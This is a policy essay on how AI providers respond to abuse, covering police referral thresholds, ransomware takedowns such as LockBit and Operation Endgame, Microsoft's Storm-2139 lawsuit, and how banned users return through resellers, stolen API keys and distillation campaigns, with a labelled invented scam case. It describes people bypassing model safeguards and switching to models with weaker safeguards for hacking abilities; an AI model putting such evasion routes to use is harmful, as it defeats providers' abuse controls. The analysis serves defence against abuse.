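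The provider has to inform the member state where the crime is likely to happen, or where the suspect or the victim is. If it cannot tell which state that is, for example because it knows only a network address, it informs the police in the state where it is based, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

It is unsettled whether Article 18 applies to chatbots. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on its search function, and leaves open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. A search engine is not automatically a hosting service, so the designation does not by itself make Article 18 apply.

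Saved conversations and uploaded files look like information that a provider stores for its users, though a provider could argue that the storage is incidental to producing answers. In its report on the Act for 2025, OpenAI lists ChatGPT among the covered services and reports on user notices under Article 16, which, like Article 18, applies to hosting services. But the report also covers OpenAI's public forum, which plainly hosts users' posts, so it does not settle how the company classifies private chats. The report does not mention Article 18.

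If the Tumbler Ridge user had lived in Germany and Article 18 covered her conversations, OpenAI would have found it hard to justify not telling the police, because employees who urge their company to call the police evidently suspect something. A careful provider should act as if the article applies in such cases, since wrongly failing to report could lead to a death as well as a fine.

### The case for a lower threshold

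People who plan an attack don't always describe it in full to a chatbot, as OpenAI now accepts. A rule that requires a target, a weapon and a date before the provider calls the police will miss some of them. The police may also have information the provider lacks, such as records of earlier visits to the home or a registered gun. A provider that insists on proving a threat credible before it calls is judging without that evidence.

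Giansante also argues that incentives will tend to push AI companies towards inaction if they set their own reporting thresholds. She points to banks, which have to report suspected money laundering, and health professionals, who often have to report dangerous patients. Lawmakers impose these duties, she says, because they do not trust institutions to set their own reporting standards when public safety is at stake.

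The bank comparison also shows the risk of over-reporting. American banks file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, many of them to protect themselves. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the police followed up a median of about 4%. The institute has an interest in a low figure because banks want to file fewer reports, but the basic problem is real. Companies will send too many reports if they can be fined for staying silent but not for reporting needlessly.

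### The case against it

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, warns in The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to send false alarms to the police. He reads the bill's crisis rule too broadly when he suggests that it could expose conversations to the RCMP, because the rule directs users to a service and does not send their messages anywhere. His worry about the reporting rule is better founded, because a company that has to disclose how many warnings it gave may fear that a low number will look negligent after the next attack.

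Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. Police normally need a court's permission to read private messages, and a very low threshold for reporting to them would let them receive many of the same messages without it.

False alarms hurt people. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. A police visit to someone's home can do more harm. About a fifth of the people American police have shot dead since 2015 showed signs of mental illness, according to the Washington Post's database. Because real attackers are rare, most people flagged by a loose reporting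 rule will be innocent, as with matched accounts.

Users who expect to be reported to the police may also stop asking for help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Nobody seems to have measured how many users would stay silent if they expected a referral, but a person who hides violent thoughts from a chatbot may not tell anyone else either.

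The same warning can also have different results in different countries. In Canada it might lead to a talk with an officer and a psychiatric assessment. Elsewhere it might lead to a beating, or give the secret police a reason to arrest a critic who wrote angrily about a minister. A provider that applies one threshold worldwide will therefore expose some users to much greater danger than others.

On balance, a provider should report a user to the police on reasonable suspicion of serious violence if the police are accountable and able to respond without force. Otherwise, it should require stronger evidence and look for another way to protect the intended victim. Judging governments this way is uncomfortable for a company, but a single global rule involves the same judgement without making it explicit.

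### Making a referral

#### Who reviews

A trained reviewer should read the conversation, and a second person experienced in assessing threats should advise on hard cases. One of them has to be available at night. A manager who overrules a recommendation to call the police should write down why. British Columbia's central allegation is about such a decision, and a written reason would help either side.

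#### Which police force to call

The provider has to work out where the user is and, if it can, where the intended victim is. A billing address and a phone number are better evidence than a network address, which may belong to a VPN. Dialling 911 from California reaches a Californian dispatcher, so a provider needs a list of foreign contacts checked in advance. OpenAI's arrangement with Canada covers only that country, but elsewhere an American company can ask the FBI, which has offices in many embassies, to pass the warning on. If the user and the victim are in different countries, police in both countries need the warning.

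#### What to send

An American provider can send account records straight to foreign police, but not conversations. The Stored Communications Act's emergency exception lets a provider disclose conversations only to American authorities, and only when it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The safest course is therefore to send the records abroad and give the conversations to the FBI at the same time. A European provider can rely on its legitimate interests, because under a recital of the GDPR, reporting possible crimes and threats to public security to the authorities counts as a legitimate interest.

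The warning should quote the worrying passages with their dates and enough context to show whether the user was writing fiction. It should state what the provider does not know, such as whether the user owns a weapon. The provider should not send the whole chat history, which would slow the officer down and expose far more than the case requires, but should preserve it in case a court orders its disclosure.

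#### How to record the decision

Whether or not a provider refers a case to the police, it should record the evidence, the version of the criteria it used, the names of the people who decided, and any disagreement among them. It should review the case again if the user returns under another name or if it changes its criteria. After a referral, it should ask the police what happened so that it can learn which warnings were useful.

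### The invented case: the man with the guards

Three weeks after the bans, a lawyer at the American provider rereads the appeal from the user who wrote that guards had told him what to type, and who gave his name and his home town in Kenya. The reviewer had filed it as possible evidence of a crime against the user, but had not passed it to anyone who could call the police. The lawyer sends it to the referral team.

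The team finds four conversations in which a man asked ChatGPT how to treat burns and whether a Kenyan passport could be replaced from abroad. His logins point to a town where, according to news reports, the local police protect the scam compounds. Calling the police there could get him hurt, so the team decides against it.

The company may pass on the appeal because it was the recipient. The conversations go only to the FBI, under the emergency exception. One member of the team asks how they can call it an emergency after three weeks. The team agrees that the danger has not passed and notes the delay in the record. The FBI forwards the warning to the Kenyan embassy responsible for that country.

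The provider also sends Hanover the records of the other 49 accounts. In a covering note, it warns the detective that some of the people behind them may be prisoners and asks him not to share their names with the police in the town. When he calls the next morning to ask how many are prisoners, the investigator tells him that she knows of one.

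## Taking down a whole operation: the example of ransomware

The two providers in the invented case have closed 100 accounts, but the scam group still has its staff, its scripts and the German bank account that victims pay into. It needs only a few email addresses to open new accounts. Police had a similar problem with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Since about 2021 they have tried to take down whole gangs at once, in many countries.

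### What a joint takedown adds

Most large ransomware gangs run a service in which a core team writes the malware and operates the website, while customers called affiliates break into companies and share the ransoms with the team. LockBit, the biggest such service until 2024, had 194 affiliates. Arresting an affiliate in one country or closing a server in another left the rest of the operation running. An AI provider's account ban has a similarly limited effect, since it takes one tool away from some of a group's workers.

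Police can reach evidence, money and people that a provider can't. A seized server may hold the gang's customer list, its messages and the keys to victims' files. Freezing the gang's money hurts it even if it can replace a server in an hour. Arrests remove skilled members, and publishing a leader's name makes customers wonder whom else the police have identified. The countries involved have to act at nearly the same time, because a gang that loses a server in the Netherlands can empty the one in Finland that evening.

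### The Ransomware Task Force

The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, set up the Ransomware Task Force in December 2020. The institute's *Ransomware Task Force of 60+ Members From Industry, Government, Law Enforcement* (2021) lists eight lead organisations, including Microsoft and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Rapid7. Amazon, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also took part, according to SecureWorld (2021).

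The task force published 48 recommendations in April 2021. ASIS International's *Taskforce Issues Recommendations to Combat Rise of Ransomware* (2021) groups them under four goals: deterring attacks, making ransomware less profitable, helping organisations prepare, and responding better. The priorities in ThreatDown's *Task Force delivers strategic plan to address global ransomware problem* (2021) include an intelligence-led campaign, mandatory reporting of attacks, recovery funds and tighter regulation of cryptocurrency. The task force wanted the United States to lead the international work.

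Governments acted on several of these:

- In September 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned a cryptocurrency exchange, Suex, for handling ransom payments.
- In October 2021 the White House brought together about 30 countries, which became the Counter Ransomware Initiative.
- In November 2021 Congress created a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund.
- In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report ransom payments within 24 hours. The duty depends on a detailed rule from CISA, which postponed it from 2025 to 2026.

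The task force deserves only part of the credit. Eight days after its report, a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast, and gave politicians a stronger reason to act. The members could not agree on one major question, whether to ban ransom payments.

### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

The initiative has grown quickly, from 36 countries and the European Union in 2022 (Counter Ransomware Initiative, 2022) to 50 members a year later and 74 by October 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST contributes to ICRI for fourth year* (2025) lists 76 that December.

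Members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative exchange threat indicators through two platforms. Lithuania runs one on MISP, the sharing software that response teams use, and Israel and the United Arab Emirates run the other, called Crystal Ball. According to Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023), the members also planned a website, maintained by Australia, where a country under attack could ask the others for help. The US Treasury promised to share data for a common blacklist of cryptocurrency wallets. In 2024 Canada set up a panel through which companies advise the members, according to Counter Ransomware Initiative (2024). The initiative's statements don't include figures on how much members use these tools.

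In 2023 all 50 members endorsed a statement that institutions "under our national government authority" should not pay ransoms, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The pledge does not stop private companies from paying, and American officials had decided against a general ban. A ban would cut the gangs' income if everyone obeyed it, but a hospital that cannot open its patients' records might well break it and then have a reason to hide the attack from the police.

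At its fifth summit, in Singapore on 24 October 2025, the Counter Ransomware Initiative committed itself to helping members under attack, working with companies and denying the gangs safe haven (*Our Shared Vision and Commitment*, 2025). Its members cannot deny them safe haven where it matters most, in Russia, home to many of the gangs' leaders. Russia was not on the 2022 list, and no later statement suggests that it has joined.

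### LockBit, step by step

LockBit appeared at the end of 2019. By 2022 criminals were using it more than any other ransomware. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* attributes between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023 to LockBit.

In April 2022 French authorities opened a case at Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries work together. Eurojust (2024) reports that it held five coordination meetings and that Europol organised 27 operational meetings and four week-long technical sessions. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led the investigation, called Operation Cronos, and secretly entered LockBit's network.

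On 20 February 2024 the police took down 34 servers in eight countries, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* announced that the agency controlled the system from which affiliates launched attacks and the "leak site" where LockBit published stolen data if a victim refused to pay. The agency also had the source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys.

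| Country | Part in the operation |
|---|---|
| Britain | Led it, entered LockBit's network and hosted the command post in London |
| United States | Investigated with the British and charged four people, two of them already in custody |
| France | Opened the case at Eurojust |
| Japan | Built tools with the NCA and the FBI to unlock victims' files |
| Poland and Ukraine | Places of the two arrests |
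| Australia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland | Locations of some of the servers, along with Britain, France and the United States |
| Canada and Sweden | Supported the investigation |

The NCA used LockBit's leak site for a week to publish what it had found out about the group. In May 2024 the British, American and Australian governments named the group's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him. The United States also offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity. He told CyberScoop that the authorities had the wrong man.

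The seized records probably damaged LockBit as much as the naming of its leader, because they gave victims less reason to pay and criminals less reason to join. They showed that LockBit did not routinely delete a victim's data after payment, and that some of its decryption tools did not work. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* estimates that up to 114 of the 194 affiliates never earned a ransom, although they had paid thousands to join. After one affiliate attacked a children's hospital, LockBit publicly apologised and claimed to have expelled the attacker, who went on to build 127 more attacks.

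A third round followed in October 2024. Police arrested a suspected developer in France, two people in Britain and, in Spain, the administrator of a hosting service that had worked with LockBit, according to CyberScoop's *Multinational police effort hits sections of Lockbit ransomware operation* (2024).

All this took time, and affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, while the case at Eurojust was already open. A provider that watches a scam group for two days before banning it faces, on a smaller scale, the same choice between acting at once and learning more first. The police had a stronger reason to wait, since closing a few servers in 2022 would hardly have stopped 194 affiliates.

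### What LockBit did afterwards

LockBit opened a new leak site within days of the takedown. The NCA found that the group padded it with earlier victims and victims of other gangs. By May 2024 the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and average monthly attacks in Britain had dropped by 73%. The NCA was judging its own work, but Trend Micro, a security company, also found a significant effect.

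The group then fell out of the ten most active gangs in October 2024 and claimed no victims from June to November 2025, according to Bitdefender (2026). However, Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers* (2025) reports that Check Point, another security company, found at least a dozen organisations hit by LockBit-branded attacks in September 2025. Half of those attacks used a new version of the ransomware, and the other half used an old one that anyone could have copied, because its builder had leaked in 2022.

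LockBit was again among the leading ransomware gangs in the first quarter of 2026, with 163 victims, according to Check Point's *Q1 2026 Ransomware Report* (2026). It posted fewer victims in each later quarter and had left the top ten by the third, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Researchers suspect that affiliates who had moved to rival gangs saw no reason to return.

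The takedown suppressed LockBit for almost two years and may have damaged it permanently. Police do not appear to have caught Khoroshev, and the affiliates who left kept their skills.

### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, targets the suppliers of ransomware gangs instead of the gangs themselves. The gangs often buy access to a company from someone who has already infected its computers with a "loader", a small program that installs other malware. Without loaders and the passwords stolen by similar tools, many gangs would have to do more of the work of breaking in themselves.

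In the latest phase, in November 2026, authorities in nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains behind three such tools, according to Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026). One of the tools, Gootloader, hid in fake legal documents on hacked websites. It had infected at least 25,000 computers and helped ransomware gangs attack at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million. The servers also held passwords stolen from 6.4 million victims, which the police passed to services where people can check whether theirs were among them.

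Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks* lists no arrests, but it lists 102 servers belonging to StealC, a password stealer that the police had already acted against in June. The June action was not enough, perhaps because the operators rebuilt or because the police missed some servers. The May 2025 phase had also targeted groups that re-emerged after the first phase.

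Some of Endgame's best results came from records. After the 2024 action, police used a seized database to find customers of Smokeloader, a malware service, then visited them and arrested some. In June 2026, police also identified and restricted more than €41 million in criminal cryptocurrency, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. Microsoft took part in that phase and took its own action against two of the malware tools.

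### Victims and payments, year by year

The three kinds of data on ransomware give conflicting results. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, counts ransomware incidents that banks and other financial companies report to it. Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments. Check Point counts the victims gangs name on their leak sites.

| Year | Incidents reported to FinCEN | Payments reported to FinCEN | Payments traced by Chainalysis |
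|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 1,210 | About $620 million | Not given here |
| 2023 | 1,512 | $1.1 billion | Not given here |
| 2024 | 1,476 | $734 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | Not yet published | Not yet published | $820 million, likely to rise above $900 million |

The FinCEN figures for 2023 and 2024 come from PYMNTS's *FinCEN*, and those for 2022 are calculated from the percentage increases in the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). FinCEN links the fall in 2024 to the action against LockBit and to the FBI's disruption of another gang, ALPHV, in December 2023. That is plausible, though payments fell by a third while incidents fell by only 2%. ALPHV also recovered fast enough for an affiliate to attack the American company Change Healthcare in February 2024. ALPHV's core team kept the ransom of about $22 million and shut down, and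 the affiliate complained publicly of not being paid.

FinCEN's count leaves out every victim whose payment no financial company noticed or reported. Chainalysis's estimates rise after publication because it keeps finding more payments. Its estimate for 2024 rose from $813 million to $892 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. If the estimate for 2025 grows by the same proportion, it will reach about $900 million, and the apparent fall from 2024 will disappear.

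The clearest change is that the share of victims who pay fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported by The Record and in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. But the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, so the gangs' total income barely changed.

Meanwhile, the number of victims named on the gangs' leak sites rose 78%, from 1,590 in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), to a record 2,830 in the same quarter of 2026. The number of attacks may have risen much less, because gangs mostly name victims who refuse to pay. If they attack 1,000 companies, about 280 appear on the sites when 72% pay, and 720 when only 28% pay. Some gangs also post old cases in batches, as LockBit did.

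The number of active groups rose from 85 to 117 over the same year, and 42 of the 117 had never claimed a victim before. Some of these 42 are surely old affiliates under new names. The takedowns of 2023 and 2024 probably reduced payments for a while and helped break up the largest gangs, but nothing in the data suggests they reduced the number of attacks.

### Storm-2139: a takedown in the AI business

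The closest equivalent to the LockBit takedown against AI abuse is a civil lawsuit by Microsoft, which rents out OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that outsiders were using the models with stolen API keys, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 had collected keys that customers had left publicly exposed. It built software to get around the models' safeguards, then sold access along with instructions. People used that access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

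In December 2024, Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia, initially against ten unknown people. A company can bring a civil case without waiting for the police, and a judge can issue urgent orders before the defendants are identified. Microsoft invoked the federal racketeering law, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind, and state law on interference with property and contracts. It sought damages and orders to stop the network (complaint in Microsoft, 2025).

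The court's orders let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, some members began blaming one another, and others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. The NCA had hoped for similar mistrust among LockBit's affiliates. In February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases, CyberScoop reported.

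Microsoft was still preparing its referrals to the police, and it is unclear whether any prosecution followed. An American civil judgment has little effect on somebody in Iran. The network had apparently also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, whose services the lawsuit did not protect. Losing the website must still have hurt its sales of access to all of them.

Microsoft has better numbers from the earlier case of Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts in bulk, much as unauthorised resellers do with AI accounts. After Microsoft seized the group's websites in December 2023, sign-ups fell by about 60%, roughly the share it had been identifying as abusive. The group then tried to rebuild, and Microsoft had to sue again the following July.

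Later lawsuits of this kind have mostly had other targets. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that in May 2026 the same unit acted against Fox Tempest, a service that helped criminals pass off malware as trusted software. That case concerned ransomware more than access to AI models.

### How far the comparison goes

Ransomware takedowns are a good model for acting against the resellers. Like LockBit, a transfer station that runs thousands of false accounts has a small core and many customers, and police could identify those customers from its records, as they did with Smokeloader's. It also needs a website and a way to take payment. But many of these businesses serve China, so a takedown would usually need Chinese police to act, mainly on complaints from American companies.

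This approach also suits hacking gangs that use AI models. Anthropic banned accounts of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, and in September 2026 Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old whom they link to the group. Pogorelec reports that a second alleged member, detained in Jordan, was said to be cooperating with American authorities. Nothing published connects either of them to the banned accounts, but a provider's records could help in such a case.

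The LockBit operation was possible because companies hit by ransomware quickly know they have been attacked and can call the police. With other kinds of abuse, victims often don't know or don't come forward. People who read a fake news site usually never find out that it is fake. A dissident may learn of a surveillance file only when police arrive. Romance-scam victims do find out, but many are too ashamed to report it.

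There may also be nothing to seize, since a scam group uses models that run on the providers' servers and talks to victims through ordinary messaging apps. This helps in one way, because a provider already holds the kind of records that the NCA needed almost two years to reach, and can search them in an afternoon. But it holds records only from its own service, and it has no power over the money.

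Some of the abuse isn't clearly a crime either. Distillation, for example, is mostly a breach of contract. When a state security service runs an influence campaign, that country's police will not arrest its staff. Even in an ordinary fraud case, police may arrest the wrong people, since the person at the keyboard may be a captive, and publishing his name could endanger him.

Freezing money probably transfers best of the four tools. Nearly every fraudster has to move money through a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, and either can act within hours. That makes banks at least as important to an AI provider as its competitors are.

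### The invented case: one morning in three countries

The Hanover prosecutor has the bank account, the 23 victims and both providers' records. The forged customs papers from the French provider carry the address of a parcel-tracking website, which runs on a rented server in the Netherlands. The account statements lead to a cryptocurrency exchange in Lithuania.

She asks Eurojust to arrange a call with her Dutch and Lithuanian colleagues, and they agree to act at eight on a Tuesday. That morning the bank freezes €61,000, the exchange freezes €38,000, and Dutch police copy the server and take the website offline. German police arrest the holder of the bank account, a student who had rented it out for €400 a month and has never met the group. The server holds the addresses of 140 people who had tried to track a parcel. Nine of them are victims the detective did not know about.

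The police publish a warning and a picture of the customs form, but no names. A request to the country where the group works has gone unanswered for five weeks. The managers have lost €99,000, a website and a bank account, but they still have the phone numbers of everyone they were writing to.

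## How banned users return through other providers and countries

The managers of the scam group in the invented case have lost their accounts, a website and €99,000, but they still have their victims' phone numbers. They need a model to keep writing to these people, and they have several ways to get one. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to a barrier by going elsewhere. For a banned AI user, that means moving to another account, provider, model or country. A ban is still useful if the move takes time, costs money or leaves the abuser with a worse model.

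### The routes back

The table covers the law on access to the model. German police can investigate the fraud itself whichever route the group takes, because the victims live in Germany.

| Route | Who can notice | Whose law mostly governs access |
|---|---|---|
| New account with the same provider | The provider, from its records of the old accounts | The provider's country, plus EU privacy law for users in the EU |
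| Account with another provider | The new provider, especially if somebody warns it | The new provider's country |
| Reseller | The reseller sees the customer, while the provider sees only the reseller | The reseller's country |
| Stolen API key | The key's owner, from the bill, and the provider, from a change in use | Computer-crime law where the owner, the provider and the thief are |
| Cloud platform | The cloud company, which bills the customer | The cloud company's country |
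| Foreign subsidiary | Anyone who checks who owns it | The subsidiary's country, plus American export rules if the parent is on a list |
| Open-weight model | The company that rents out the server, or nobody | The countries of the server and the user |

#### New accounts and new providers

A provider that kept good records of the banned accounts has the best chance of recognising their owner, since other providers don't have those records. It can still fail, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account. A move to a provider in another country can also change how quickly the police get evidence. In the invented case, the Hanover detective received the French provider's conversations in ten days but was still waiting for the American provider's.

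#### Resellers

A reseller hides its customers from the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests of unrelated customers. Such networks use both Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that sell Claude, and they replace each account Anthropic closes. A provider can sue, as Microsoft did with the Storm-2139 network, but an American judgment is hard to enforce in China.

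Some people use a reseller without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. One of those customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person in Chengdu. DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers' requests, including one that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. Someone Anthropic had banned could have returned to Claude this way without meaning to.

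#### Stolen keys

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50014, took AI keys from the companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks without paying for the computing. With that key, they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued their attacks on a non-profit. One member also used it to build a shop for stolen payment cards that posed as a French police website.

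Developers leave many keys exposed. The same member downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, warns providers when one of their keys appears in public code, and Anthropic then disables the key. This cooperation between companies doesn't cover keys stolen from private systems.

One theft can also give an attacker access to several providers. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 got the keys of several providers from a single AI company, then attacked about 30 more AI companies in four days. A provider that learns one of its keys was stolen should therefore check which other providers' keys were taken with it.

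#### Clouds and subsidiaries

A developer's ban may not stop an abuser who buys the same model through a cloud platform, because the cloud company usually knows the customer better than the developer does. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but it can enforce this only if it knows who owns them. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to its parent. The reseller sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

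### The distillation campaigns

The best evidence about returning abusers concerns distillation, because a few companies did it repeatedly and on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. Anthropic linked the accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and timing. Some of Moonshot's requests carried details that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

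Anthropic announced stronger checks, but DeepSeek and Moonshot kept coming.

| Company | Exchanges in the campaign disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |

The later figures include requests that the companies relayed for their customers, and Anthropic may also have become better at detection, so the increase is uncertain, but the companies did return. Alibaba had prepared for a ban, and when Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies were evidently buying from the same resellers.

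#### The American advisory

In September 2026 the US government made similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses abroad. Anthropic had accused all of these except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the paper does not name.

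The agencies describe companies that spread their requests across Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, using the model providers' own services, clouds and resellers. If a provider blocks one path, software switches to another. Developer teams also shared premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk. No single provider could see a whole campaign, so the agencies urged model providers, clouds and resellers to compare what they see. The agencies also recommended watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers.

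#### Doubts about the scale

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek kept updating its V3 model through 2025, so the agencies may have dated the campaign imprecisely. Their list of 18 models that Moonshot used includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The list also includes one Google image model twice, under its formal name and its nickname, Nano Banana.

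SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness without presenting direct evidence of it. The agencies also draw on the companies' own disclosures, so the advisory is only partly independent confirmation of what the companies reported.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability the companies copied. If each of the 16 million exchanges held 2,000 tokens (word fragments), the total would be 32 billion, or about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers teach a model to reason in a later stage, with much less text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes researchers in Shanghai who selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 examples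 for improving one of Alibaba's models.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The evidence for large-scale use of false accounts is strong, but there is much weaker evidence for the agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development.

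#### The Chinese answers

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who had not read the specific reports, attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

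The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary and generally legal. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that American AI companies are themselves being sued for training on other people's work. Neither point rebuts the accusation of using false identities and stolen cards. The Chinese companies have said less than their government in these reports. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its distillation research, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about a delayed model.

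American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, according to an American official, but made no concrete commitments.

### How much a ban achieves

Zhipu's campaign shows that pushing abusers to other models can leave them worse off. Its researchers wanted the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled their results, so they moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, where they judged the safeguards to be weaker. They still got some results from those models.

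In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. The defences mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which it produces before answering. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for a Chinese business site, describes an Anthropic test in which a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

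A second source suggests that such defences work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is a single anonymous account, and Z.AI had a reason to blame others for a delay, but the account fits Anthropic's figures.

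Closing accounts quickly matters because replacements are cheap. Suppose a reseller spends $5 on the stolen card data, phone number and email address for each new account. At 670 exchanges per account, each exchange costs under one cent. If the provider closes each account after 20 exchanges, the cost rises to 25 cents, and collecting 16 million exchanges takes 800,000 accounts instead of 24,000. 许 reports that Anthropic banned some distillers less than two hours after they began.

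These cases don't show how often ordinary banned users return. Research on other kinds of abuse suggests that displacement is often partial. In 2009, the criminologists Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of local crime prevention and found displacement in 26% of their observations. In 27%, crime also fell nearby. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied Reddit after it closed two hateful forums in 2015. Many members left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The researchers couldn't tell what those who left did elsewhere.

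AI abusers probably switch targets more readily than burglars, since changing providers takes minutes and requires no travel. Casual abusers may well give up, but a company with a training schedule to meet or a scam group with staff to pay will usually try again.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Identity checks

Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it suspects unauthorised resale or access from a country it does not serve. It bans users who fail to do so. OpenAI asks some business customers for a government document before they can use certain models.

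Criminals can use other people's identities. In one scheme that Anthropic describes, victims completed a genuine identity check through a copy of a real website, and the criminals took over the verified session. The managers of a scam compound may hold the passports of everyone who works there, and could use those identities without tricking anyone.

Identity checks also put honest users at risk. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained identity documents of about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. A journalist in a repressive country also has good reason not to hand over a passport. Providers should therefore check the identity of people who buy a great deal of access or show signs of reselling it, but not of occasional users.

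#### Bans by country or owner

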